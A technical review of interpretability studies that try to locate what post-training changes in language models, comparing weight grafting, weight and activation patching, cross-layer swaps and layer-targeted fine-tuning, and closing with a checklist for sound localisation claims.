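A grafting study of RoBERTa-base, a text encoder, reports in its summary that copying fewer than 8,500 tuned weights (0.01 percent of the total) into the original model was enough for at least 95 percent of the tuned model's performance on each of 13 classification tasks. That figure is a share of performance, not of the improvement from training. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the grafted model scored 84.7 percent and the tuned model 88.0. Since guessing would score about 50 percent, the graft recovered about 91 percent of the tuned model's gain over guessing.

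Copying the weights that had moved most worked much worse when the set was this small. So even for individual weights, the size of a change does not always match its causal effect.

A successful graft shows that one small set of changes is sufficient. Other sets might also work, and the tuned model may not rely mainly on the set the search found, because the search looks for changes that work well without the rest. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) kept the set small with an explicit penalty, whereas Panigrahi and colleagues stopped the search early. Accuracy on language tasks was similar, so the result does not seem to depend on the details of the search.

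Whether a small graft is enough depends on the optimiser. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used stochastic gradient descent. When they trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, small grafts performed poorly unless the training had penalised the total movement of the weights. Most developers use Adam or a close relative, so one shouldn't expect a typical post-trained model to contain a small set of weights that is sufficient on its own.

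Exchanging whole blocks requires no search. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) exchanged blocks between two 64-layer models trained by reinforcement learning on code, whose programs ran out of time at different rates. Although the weight changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers, exchanging layers 24 to 31 transferred about half the difference in timeouts. Exchanging layers 16 to 47 transferred nearly all of it or slightly more than all of it. These effects are much clearer than those Zhao and colleagues got from exchanging blocks in OLMo 2.

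The size of weight changes and the effect of exchanging weights can also single out the same layers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B to be less sycophantic using a penalty at layer 17, and the weights changed most in the few layers leading up to it. Copying a single trained block into the earlier DPO model recovered at most 20 percent of the reduction in sycophancy, and none if the block came after layer 17. Copying five adjacent blocks recovered up to 76 percent. The two measures probably agree because of the training method, since a penalty on the state at layer 17 gives later blocks no gradient. Ordinary post-training scores the model's final output, so gradients reach every block.

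### Weight patching on instruction following

Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with activation patching on the same models with the same score. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. Each task required following one of six IFEval constraints: answer in capital letters, use no commas, add a title, write several sections, highlight sections, or put the answer in quotation marks.

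A long answer has no single token that shows whether the model is following the instruction, so they scored an internal direction instead:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the instruction.
2. Run the tuned model on both, and average the difference between its hidden states at one chosen position. This gives an instruction direction v for each layer.
3. Add v to the base model at different layers, and keep the layer where this best restores instruction following. In the 3B model this was layer 17 of 28.
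4. Score a model by F, the similarity between its hidden state at that layer and position and the direction v.

They then patched one component c at a time into the base model and computed its recovery:

E(c) = average over x of [F(patched model, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)].

Both kinds of patch use the same formula. A weight patch puts component c's tuned weights into the base model, and an activation patch puts in c's tuned activation on the same prompt. The components were attention heads and MLP neurons. A neuron here means one intermediate coordinate of an MLP, together with the weights that compute it and those that write its result to the residual stream.

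On the capital-letters task, activation patching picked out mainly attention heads in the middle layers and some nearby neurons, while weight patching picked out mostly neurons in shallow layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the shallow neurons contain what the model learned, and that the heads collect the resulting signal and pass it on.

This is the pattern we would expect if the heads were relays. However, the experiment could miss what a head learned, because it exchanged only each head's query and output weights. It left out the key and value weights because several heads share them in the two newer models. As a result, a learned change in those weights would not count for any head.

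### Do the neurons feed the heads?

If the neurons found by weight patching supply the heads, tracing backwards from the heads should lead to the same neurons. For each of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest, Sun and colleagues looked for the 200 upstream neurons whose weight changes would most help that head raise the score. On average, 35% of the neurons in these lists were also in the weight-patching list for the 3B model, compared with 34% for the 8B model and 37% for the 13B model. Two random lists of 200 would share almost none, since the 3B model has more than 200,000 neurons.

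The overlap is less impressive than it looks, because both lists are computed from the same weight changes and the gradient of F. For neurons, the effect of weight patching was mostly estimated by multiplying each weight's change by that gradient and summing the products. The tracing score multiplies the same weight changes by the part of the gradient that passes through the head's input. A neuron with a large estimated effect therefore tends to score highly in both lists. The capital-letters task, the paper's main example, also had the highest average overlap in all three models (0.51 in the 3B model, where the lowest was 0.25).

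The estimate is less accurate in larger models. It recovered 80 percent of the 1,000 neurons with the largest exact effects in the 3B model, but only 53 and 49 percent in the other two. Patching every neuron exactly took about 25 hours in the 3B model and 20 days in the 13B model, while the estimate took under half a minute in each.

### Disabling and restoring the components

Sun and colleagues also tested how groups of components affected whether the model followed the instruction. On the capital-letters task, disabling a few of the heads found by activation patching sharply reduced performance, but restoring the same heads in the base model recovered little of it. Disabling the neurons found by weight patching reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more.

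This supports the view that the heads are necessary but cannot produce the behaviour by themselves. However, the restoration test is a one-sided comparison of the two methods because it restores components by copying their weights. A relay must fail such a test, since its inputs still come from the base model. Restoring equal percentages of heads and neurons also favours the neurons, because in the 3B model a given percentage of neurons contains four times as many weights as the same percentage of heads (counting query and output weights).

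A comparison among the neurons avoids this imbalance. Restoring 2,000 upstream neurons found for one task usually produced more recovery on that task than on any of the other five. So the selected neurons contain something specific to the instruction, and the recovery does not come only from making the base model slightly more like the tuned one.

The scores were also useful for merging models. Sun and colleagues combined a coding model and an instruction-following model, giving each more weight in the components where it scored higher. The merged model averaged 37.8 across six benchmarks, compared with 34.1 for plain weight averaging, and most of the gain came from IFEval. For a coding and a mathematics model, an existing merging method did slightly better than theirs. The comparison doesn't include a merge with shuffled scores, so it's hard to say how much of the gain depends on choosing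 the right components.

### How much depends on the chosen direction?

All the rankings of upstream components depend on one direction at one layer. The score misses components that affect the behaviour by another route, as well as those after the chosen layer, which run too late to change it. Sun and colleagues therefore scored later layers by how closely the next-token probabilities match those of the tuned model. By that score, later neurons were also important, and restoring them recovered much of the behaviour. So the finding that weight patching favours shallow neurons applies to how the direction forms, and the complete behaviour may well involve changes in later layers too.

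The choice of tasks is a bigger concern. The experiment covers only the six IFEval constraints for which adding the direction to the base model restored the behaviour well. The rest were dropped because their directions were too weak. But adding a direction works only if the base model's later layers can already act on it, so the selection favours tasks where those layers had little to learn. If training had to change both the signal and the layers that respond to it, adding the direction would probably fail, and the task would have been left out. The six tasks show that shallow neurons can be the source of a learned behaviour, but they can't show how common this is.

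### Combining early and late layers

To test directly whether late changes need early ones, Zhou splits each model at about 60 percent of its depth and runs all four combinations of base or tuned early layers with base or tuned late layers. Both models first continue a prompt until their preferred next tokens differ. The score Y is then the logit of the tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token. Writing the early layers first, the gain from the tuned late layers is

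- after base states: Δ_base = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)
- after tuned states: Δ_tuned = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

The interaction is C = Δ_tuned − Δ_base. If C is zero, the late layers add the same amount whether the early layers are base or tuned. If C is positive, they add more when the early layers are also tuned.

The table shows average scores over five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with the all-base combination set to zero. The letter e is the amount that tuned early layers add to the score when the late layers are base.

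| Early layers | With base late layers | With tuned late layers | Gain from tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Tuned | e | e + 2.44 | 2.44 |

The interaction is 2.44 − 0.76 = 1.68 logits, so more than two thirds of the late layers' gain in the tuned model requires the tuned early layers. The early layers' gain also depends on the late layers. As the columns show, the tuned early layers add e logits when the late layers are base and e + 1.68 when the late layers are tuned.

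The difference is large enough to change which token the model picks. With the tuned late layers, the tuned model's token moved into first place in 22 percent of cases when those layers received base states and in 51 percent when they received tuned states. The interaction was positive in all five pairs and at every split Zhou tried, from 40 percent of the depth to just before the final block, where it was still 0.34 logits.

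These figures come from positions where the two models first disagree, which are not typical tokens. The interaction was 56 percent as large at randomly chosen later disagreements as at first disagreements. The models probably agree on the next token at most positions, so an average over all tokens would provide little information about either the early or the late layers.

### A late change that works without the early one

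In OpenMath2, which is based on Llama-3.1-8B, the late layers' contribution hardly depended on the changes in earlier layers. On mathematics prompts, the late layers added 3.43 logits when they received the base model's states and 3.28 when they received OpenMath2's own. The interaction of −0.15 is indistinguishable from zero, so it seems fair to call the late layers' contribution self-contained in this case.

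Other models trained from the same base behave differently. On a common set of 1,400 prompts, the interaction was −0.54 for OpenMath2, 1.57 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version, and 0.46, 1.73 and 2.20 for the SFT, DPO and final versions of Tulu. The three Tulu values don't measure quite the same thing, because each version first disagrees with the base model at different tokens. The increase after SFT therefore doesn't establish that preference training makes late layers more dependent on early ones, and Zhou warns against reading the values as the effects of the training stages.

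Zhou also continued training the base model on code or on biomedical text, and found interactions of about zero on the common prompts, so not all further training creates a strong dependence. This is weak evidence about how computation is divided within these models, because the interaction would also be near zero if the extra training hardly affected the answers to these prompts. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction was 0.28.

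### Same responses, different cues

Released models differ in too many ways to show what causes the dependence, so Zhou trained pairs of models, based on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to produce identical responses. Each training example asked for an answer in plain form, in the JSON or XML data format, or spelled backwards. One model in each pair received this request in ordinary language, while the other received a made-up code, such as "::DAX::", whose meaning it had to learn. Both trained on the same problems and responses with the same settings, and Zhou repeated the training with three random seeds.

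| Base model | Seed | Interaction with ordinary instruction | Interaction with new code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | 0.83 | 3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | 0.37 | 9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62 | 1.58 | 5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | −3.82 | 2.91 | +6.73 |

On average, changing only the cue raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. All the models produced the requested form at least 99.8 percent of the time, so a failure to learn one version does not explain the difference. A likely explanation, which Zhou also suggests, is that the base model's early layers already represent an ordinary instruction in a way that tuned late layers can use, but have no such representation of a new code and may have to learn to interpret it.

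The Llama results complicate this account. Five of the six interactions are negative, meaning that the tuned late layers raised the correct token more after base states than after tuned ones. In those runs, the early and late changes seem to partly substitute for each other. The interaction was negative even for two of the models that had to learn the codes, so their late layers must have been able to use a code in states from a model never trained on it.

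The direction of the Qwen effect held up better than its size, which also depends on the score. Zhou changed the competing token used in the score during the analysis, because the original choice differed between the two versions in nearly every case. When measured by the correct token's logit alone, the effect was 4.13 in Llama and 2.15 in Qwen, where the confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 5.05.

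A weight-difference norm would have missed this effect. The norms of the updates were between 9.19 and 9.71 for all the Qwen models and between 10.68 and 10.84 for all the Llama models. Yet two updates of nearly the same size, trained to produce the same responses, left the late layers dependent on the early ones to very different degrees. These norms are totals for the whole model, so the two versions could still have placed their changes at different depths.

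### When no unique division exists

The late layers' share of the effect depends on the order in which we exchange the layers. In the five-pair average, it is 0.76 logits if we exchange the late layers before the early ones and 2.44 if we exchange them afterwards. The total is the same in both cases, so the 1.68-logit difference counts towards whichever part we exchange last. No measurement can show which part it belongs to, because it appears only when both parts are tuned.

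For example, in a model with two blocks, block 1 multiplies a harm signal from the prompt by a weight w₁, and block 2 multiplies the result by w₂. If the harm signal is 1, the refusal score is w₁w₂. Both weights are 0 in the base model and 1 in the tuned model. Changing only one of the base model's weights to its tuned value leaves the score at 0, because the other weight is still 0, while changing both gives the tuned model's score of 1.

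| How we assign the effect | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one tuned weight into the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Copy one base weight into the tuned model | 1 | 1 |
| Copy one tuned output into the base model | 0 | 1 |
| Change the weights in order, block 1 first | 0 | 1 |
| Change the weights in order, block 2 first | 1 | 0 |
| Average over both orders | ½ | ½ |

Every row is a correct calculation on the same pair of models. Copying tuned weights into the base model suggests that neither block matters, while copying base weights into the tuned model suggests that each block accounts for the whole effect. Patching activations into the base model points to block 2, because block 2's output already includes the effect of block 1.

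Averaging over the orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, always gives shares that add up to the total. Averaging the gradient along the straight line between the two models gives the same halves here. But the halves follow from a rule for splitting what the blocks do jointly, and the same rule gives the same answer for models that work quite differently:

| How the two changes combine | Block 1 alone | Block 2 alone | Both | Interaction | Average share of each |
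|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | ½ |
| Each adds half | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |

If the behaviour needs the changes to both blocks, restoring one block to its base weights removes the behaviour completely. If each change adds half, restoring one block removes half of the behaviour, and if either change is enough, restoring one block removes none of it. Someone who knew only that each block had a share of one half could not predict which of these would happen.

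Real components can combine this way too. Sun and colleagues found that disabling a fairly small set of shallow neurons could make instruction following collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. A ranking based on disabling neurons one at a time could miss the whole set. Testing every combination would avoid this, but even a model with 32 blocks has about 4.3 billion combinations of base and tuned blocks, so researchers must choose which to test.

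## Does the layer a measure picks turn out to be the layer to train?

If a measure correctly identifies the layer that carries a behaviour, training that layer should be a good way to change the behaviour. Several studies have tested this, and in most of them, training layers chosen with a measure worked little or no better than training fixed or randomly chosen layers.

### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

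The best-known test concerns facts learned in pretraining, not behaviour learned in post-training. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly, such as which country a university is in. For each fact and layer they compared two numbers:

1. **Tracing effect.** They added noise to the embeddings of the subject (here the university's name), so that the model lost the answer. They then restored the original outputs of five adjacent MLPs at one token and recorded what share of the lost probability came back. This is called causal tracing.
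2. **Edit success.** They used ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They recorded how far the probability of that answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

ROME's developers chose to edit layer 6 of GPT-J because of average tracing results. Across facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and edit success there was −0.13, though it should be positive if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. In a regression over all the tested layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

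These numbers partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held where scores varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance in scores on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percent.

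Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still see some use in tracing. It had helped to show that MLPs at the subject's last token are important for recalling facts, and ROME does work better at that token than at others. But tracing didn't predict the best layer to edit for a given fact.

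Tracing can look more favourable when results are averaged over many facts. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, edited 500 facts at once in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Edits worked at many depths but best in the early to middle layers, which partly overlapped with the tracing peak. This is compatible with the earlier result, because tracing could find a good region for facts in general and still not distinguish one fact from another. Park and Jo still chose their layers by trying edits at different depths.

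*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) found that another kind of localization did help. The researchers fine-tuned three models to name the wrong sport for chosen athletes, training only selected components. One selection came from causal tracing, and another consisted of the MLP layers where a simple classifier improved fastest at reading the athlete's sport from the model's internal state, which suggests that the model looks up the fact there. The selections had equal numbers of parameters.

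Edits made by training the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, with accuracy more than 40 percent higher than for the other selections. They were also harder to undo. When Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on half of the original facts, up to 63 percent of the other half came back after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. Training the layers picked by causal tracing often worked no better than training the whole model. So localization can be useful for training, but the advantage may appear only in tests of how far an edit generalises and how long it lasts. The advantage also depended on the task. For example, most selections did about equally well when the aim was to change the sport of every basketball player.

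### Adapters on blocks chosen by different measures

Asiaee ran a more direct test for fine-tuning. After patching had identified components that carried much of the gain in Pythia-410M, Asiaee went back to the base model and trained LoRA adapters on selected blocks, to see whether patching also identified good blocks to train. There were five ways to choose the blocks:

- the blocks containing the attention heads with the highest patching scores
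- the blocks whose weights had changed most in full fine-tuning
- the blocks whose activations differed most between the training subject and other subjects
- random blocks
- all 24 blocks, with a lower adapter rank to keep the size equal

The first four methods adapted 6, 12 or 18 blocks at ranks of 4, 8 or 16, which gave nine settings. Within each setting, all adapters had the same number of trainable parameters. Each adapter trained on 256 examples. The table shows the average loss (lower is better) on test questions over the nine settings and three random seeds.

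| Blocks trained | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest patching scores | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Largest weight change | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| Largest activation difference | 1.299 | 0.733 | 1.222 |
| Random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| All 24 | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |
| *No training* | 2.173 | 4.527 | 9.726 |
| *Full fine-tuning* | 1.051 | 0.714 | 1.350 |

Neither patching scores nor weight change was a useful guide to which blocks to train. On GSM8K, the blocks with the highest patching scores gave the worst result of the five, trailing random blocks by 0.032, or about 3 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning. On MMLU and PubMedQA, they had the lowest average loss and beat random blocks in all three seeds, but the margin was smaller than the variation between seeds. The blocks with the largest weight change matched random blocks on GSM8K and did slightly worse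 on the other two.

GSM8K is a better test than MMLU, which could hardly have shown a difference between choices of blocks. The MMLU gain comes mostly from learning when to stop, and even the worst choice of blocks achieved more than 99 percent of that gain.

The two measures also ranked mostly different blocks highest. The six blocks with the highest patching scores and the six with the largest weight changes typically had one block in common, while two random sets of six would share 1.5 on average. Yet adapters on either set performed almost equally well.

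The experiment may understate how useful patching is for choosing blocks. Asiaee chose blocks by the scores of their attention heads, although MLPs were among the highest-ranked components. Adapting a quarter or more of the model also limits how much a good choice can help. But Asiaee found no advantage for patching when adapting only one to three blocks either. On PubMedQA, random blocks were ahead by 0.053 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.114), and on MMLU the difference was close to zero. This smaller test did not include GSM8K.

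On PubMedQA, narrower adapters did somewhat better than adapters on whole blocks. Asiaee trained only the highest-ranked head in each of 18 blocks, raising the adapter rank to keep the number of parameters nearly the same. The average loss was 1.010, compared with 1.287 for whole-block adapters. However, one of the three seeds showed no difference, and Asiaee didn't test random heads, so the improvement may come from the shape of the adapter rather than the choice of heads.

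### Training only the middle layers

Zhao and colleagues divided OLMo 2 models into five equal segments by depth and trained LoRA adapters on only some of them. In the 7B model, adapters on a single segment reached 0.375 accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 0.28 for adapters on all layers. They call this segment upper-middle, but they write it as 01000 and the bottom segment as 10000, so it seems to be the second segment from the input.

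The reported gains over all-layer adapters were smaller in the other models. Adapters in the second and third segments scored best in the 32B model (0.32 compared with 0.29 for all layers), and adapters in the middle three scored best in the 13B model (0.30 compared with 0.27). These differences of 0.03 could be partly chance, and choosing the best of several configurations after seeing their scores tends to exaggerate the gain. It is also unclear how well the comparison controls for adapter size. Zhao and colleagues say that the number of trainable parameters was nearly constant, but also that the best configuration in the 32B model used fewer than the all-layer adapter.

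The absolute scores are also odd, because the 32B model's best score was lower than the 7B model's, when a larger model of the same family should be better at school mathematics. Something in the training or scoring probably held the models back, in which case the best segment might be the one where training did the least damage. The 13B model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on instruction prompts fits this explanation. It was 14.53 for the base model, 14.54 after training on middle segments and 14.70 after training on all layers.

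A finer division suggests more strongly that the late layers are a bad place to train than that the middle layers are an especially good one. Zhao and colleagues split the 13B model into ten segments and tested it on recognising toxic text. Accuracy was 0.450 when they trained the first segment, 0.477 for the fifth and 0.382 for the last. The first segment was therefore only 0.027 below the fifth, while the last was 0.095 below it.

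In the same study, weights and hidden states had changed most near the output, so training the layers that change most would have been a bad choice, at least in this setup. But those late layers may still carry much of what ordinary SFT teaches, even if a model learns the task better when only its middle layers are trained. It is also unclear whether restricting training to some layers helps in general. In Asiaee's experiment, adapters on all layers had the lowest loss of the five on GSM8K but the highest on PubMedQA.

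### Why locating and training come apart

Different weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model has two blocks that multiply an input by w₁ and then by w₂. Both weights start at 1, and training should make the output four times as large. Training both blocks could give weights of 2 and 2, training only the first gives 4 and 1, and training only the second gives 1 and 4. All three models compute the same function, so the success of training only the first block doesn't show whether ordinary training would change both.

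Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found this kind of freedom in a real model. They selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best let a classifier tell true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful and worked much better than doing the same at random heads, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads are special.

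But when Wang and Veitch trained the edit instead of computing it from average activations, editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and about as well as editing all heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own. The edit writes its result through the chosen head, but its strength can depend on all the heads in that layer. Trained edits therefore worked in places that the original method would have ruled out.

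An edit can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) connect the dormant pathways that can mislead patching to rank-one edits of facts. They offer this to explain why the success of an edit doesn't match where tracing locates the fact.

A second difference is that a patch supplies activations that an adapter would have to produce. In the four-block model that learned to refuse, patching in block 3's tuned output makes the base model refuse. Training block 3 alone would require teaching it to recognise harmful requests, because the base model's block 1 doesn't mark them. This could work if the residual stream contains enough other information about the request. But then training block 4 could work too, even though post-training never changed block 4 and patching its output has no effect.

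Asiaee separates the two requirements in a bound. Let δ be the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and those of the tuned model, and let ε be the average distance between the outputs of some adapter and those of the patched model. Then

loss of the adapter ≤ loss of the tuned model + L(δ + ε),

where L limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs. Patching can show that δ is small, but ε depends on what the adapter is able to compute. The bound also works in one direction only. If both distances are small, the adapter must do well, but if δ is large, an adapter at the same place may still do well by computing the answer in another way. And even if a good adapter exists, training may not find it.

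Whether training a single block reaches the desired output can depend on the block's depth. Suppose a model has two blocks that each multiply their input by a weight, the weights start at 1 and 0.1, and the output should become 4 times the input. Training only the first block means moving its weight from 1 to 40, while training only the second means moving its weight from 0.1 to 4. If every step is the same size, the first block needs ten times as many steps. A researcher who gave both blocks the same number of steps would conclude that the second is the better place to train, but the difference comes from the starting weights.

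Successfully training a behaviour into a layer shows that the layer can learn it under the chosen conditions, but doesn't settle whether ordinary post-training put it there. Failure doesn't settle the question either, since a different learning rate, adapter or amount of data might have worked.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) could check this against a known location. They taught models the personal details of invented people, restricting training on each group of profiles to its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. They then applied unlearning methods, which train a model to stop revealing chosen information. To see whether a method had acted on the right weights, they ranked the weights by its changes and calculated how often one that stored the information came above one that didn't, with 0.5 expected by chance.

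For email addresses in the 1B model, a leading method called SimNPO scored 0.515, so it had hardly targeted the right weights. Yet it suppressed the addresses nearly as well as a method that could change only those weights, which scored 0.915. But after further training on other people's details, more of the addresses resurfaced in the SimNPO model. The two methods also had different training objectives, so location may not be the only reason. For numerical details such as phone numbers, Boglioni and colleagues found both methods equally resistant to resurfacing, so even lasting removal doesn't show that training changed the weights where the information was.

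## What would a sound claim about location require?

Training a behaviour into a layer doesn't show where ordinary post-training put it, so a claim about location needs other evidence. Researchers can gather this evidence in nine steps, each of which prevents a particular error.

1. Name the behaviour, the inputs and the score. Otherwise a result about exam knowledge, or about when to stop writing, can pass for a result about alignment.
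2. State whether the claim concerns changed weights, changed states or causal role. A block can rank first on one of these and last on another.
3. Report the relative norm of each matrix's change, and a similarity index with its sample size and a null (the value expected by chance). Raw norms favour large matrices, and CKA can be close to 1 for unrelated states when the inputs are few.
4. Separate local from inherited change by giving both versions of a block the same input. Otherwise late blocks get the credit for early changes.
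5. Patch in both directions. One direction can't show whether activations are both sufficient and necessary.
6. Run the late blocks of both models on both models' states. A late change may work only together with earlier ones.
7. Compare the chosen components with random sets of the same size. Exchanging almost any large part of a model has some effect.
8. Exchange the chosen components together, and measure other behaviours too. Separate patches can count one chain twice, and a patch can improve one score while damaging the rest of the model.
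9. Repeat the study with other seeds, prompts and model families. A single run can't separate a general pattern from an accident.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show what each kind of evidence can establish. If a classifier can predict from a layer's states whether the model will refuse, the layer carries information about refusal but may not compute it. If overwriting those states changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the tested prompts. But an intervention elsewhere might have the same effect, so the result doesn't identify a unique location.

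The score also has to reflect the behaviour of interest. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind causal claims, lists this among the assumptions of activation patching. Zhou tested it for differences in next-token scores (logits), using GSM8K problems. Zhou found the first substantive token on which Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version disagreed, forced one model's choice or the other's, and let the tuned model finish. The tuned model solved 74.9 percent of the problems after its own token and 71.7 percent after the base model's. The token choices therefore affect answers, but far less than a large difference in logits might suggest.

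### Checking the parent checkpoint and the null

Before subtracting weights, researchers should confirm that the tuned model descends from the base model they are using. Altaf (2026) found in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that the released SFT model of OLMo 2 1B has a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of the base model. The SFT model seems to descend from a mid-training checkpoint that the developers published separately, with which it has a cosine similarity of 0.995. Zhao and colleagues included this model size in their comparison, so it is worth checking which version of the base model they used.

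This mistake is easy to miss because the difference between two unrelated models can look like a fine-tuning update. The false update's stable rank was 0.077 of its maximum, compared with 0.080 for the real update and 0.336 for random noise. Differing from a noise baseline is therefore weak evidence that a pattern comes from alignment training.

A better control is a model trained in the same way on data without the alignment content. Altaf ran DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B with real preference labels, and again with half the labels swapped at random so that they taught no preference. The two updates were about equally concentrated. Of all the training data Altaf tried, text with scrambled word order gave the most concentrated update, so a low-rank update is not a sign of alignment.

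*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends another null, running the same analysis on a network with random weights. For a base and a tuned model, the natural equivalent is a random weight change as large as the real one. Altaf used such a change to test an earlier argument that post-training must be superficial because it barely alters the effective rank of a model's weights. The random change also barely altered that rank, but it cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 60 to 5 percent.

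A similarity index should be compared with two null baselines: its value after shuffling one model's inputs, and its value for two training runs that differ only in random seed. Without these baselines, we can't interpret a CKA of 0.97, because it could be close to either.

### Exchanges that pass one test and fail another

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) applies many of these controls to three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The models revise a draft after a program reports exactly what is wrong with it, for example that it is ten words too long. The study used one set of drafts to choose groups of adjacent blocks, then used other drafts to confirm the effects of restoring those blocks' base weights.

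Restoring the base weights in the first nine blocks of the tuned Qwen3-8B model raised the share of harmful edits, those that moved the draft further from its target length, by 62 percentage points. But copying the same blocks and the output layers from the tuned model into the base model didn't transfer the skill, and it raised the share of harmful edits by about 30 points. The tuned model depends on its own weights in those blocks, but they are not enough to improve the base model.

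Gemma-2-9B shows why the control set matters. Copying tuned blocks 21 to 30 and the output layers into the base model raised the share of edits in the right direction from 51 to 74 percent. Copying the output layers and scattered blocks with the same number of parameters raised it to 63.5 percent, so about half of the gain didn't depend on choosing blocks 21 to 30.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model edited in the right direction 25 percent of the time. This rose to 59 percent with tuned blocks 8 to 15, 47 percent with tuned output layers, and 81 percent with both. The separate gains add up to the joint gain, so there is no sign of double counting. However, the combined model was less accurate than the base model on the size of the required edit, and it completed only 10 of 120 full revision tasks. Scoring only the direction of edits would have made the transfer look successful.

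Sets with the same number of weights can differ in how much those weights changed. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and then kept only some of the changes. Keeping the changes to a chosen set of attention weights preserved 48 to 82 percent of the improvement in loss across five settings. Random sets with the same number of weights in each layer preserved 26 to 61 percent. The choice of weights clearly mattered, but the study didn't match the norms of the changes, so the chosen weights may also have changed more.

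*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) offers three tests for a circuit inside one model that can be adapted to a set of exchanged components. First, exchanging the set should reproduce the behaviour about as well as exchanging everything. Second, exchanging everything else should have no effect on the behaviour. Third, removing any member of the set should reduce the effect more than removing an irrelevant component would.

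### Repeating the search

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's causal effect varies a lot between inputs, and that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of one model on one task, circuits found with different but defensible settings were still more stable than random circuits of the same size (instability of 0.27 versus 0.42). A study should therefore report how often each component reappears across repeated searches, not only which components one search found.

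Researchers should also fix their choices before they look at the test data. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a small effect in one model that was distinguishable from zero on the inputs used for selection (+0.0018) but not on the test inputs (−0.0006). Researchers who pick the layer with the largest effect and report that effect on the same prompts risk this kind of exaggeration.

### The evidence in *Alignment is Localized*

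In *Alignment is Localized*, Archie Chaudhury concludes that preference alignment sits in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B. The study uses 80 pairs of answers from a dataset by Anthropic in which people marked one answer of each pair as better. The score is the margin

Δlog p = log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer).

Patching the tuned model's hidden states into the base model, one layer at a time, raised this margin mainly in the middle layers.

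Chaudhury then used LASSO, a regression that sets the coefficients of less useful predictors to zero, to predict the gain from how far apart the two models' final-token states were at each of the 16 layers. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient. Chaudhury also rebuilt the tuned states from their four largest components, and patching in the rebuilt states had nearly the same effect as the full patch.

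As controls, Chaudhury patched from the base model into the tuned one and replaced states with Gaussian noise or with the base model's own states. These interventions changed little. In another control, mixing in a growing share of the tuned states steadily raised the margin. Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers one model family and part of one dataset, and tests only linear interventions on single layers.

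| Requirement | What the study provides |
|---|---|
| Behaviour, inputs and score | All three, but no stated correction for answer length |
| Type of claim | A conclusion about where alignment is encoded, from evidence about the causal role of states |
| Norms, similarity index and null | Distances between final-token states only |
| Local and inherited change | Not separated |
| Both directions | Tested, with little effect from base to tuned |
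| Late blocks on both models' states | Not reported |
| Random and size-matched sets | Noise and self-replacement, but no random components |
| Joint recovery and off-target effects | Not measured |
| Seeds, prompts and model families | One pair of models and one sample of 80 answer pairs |

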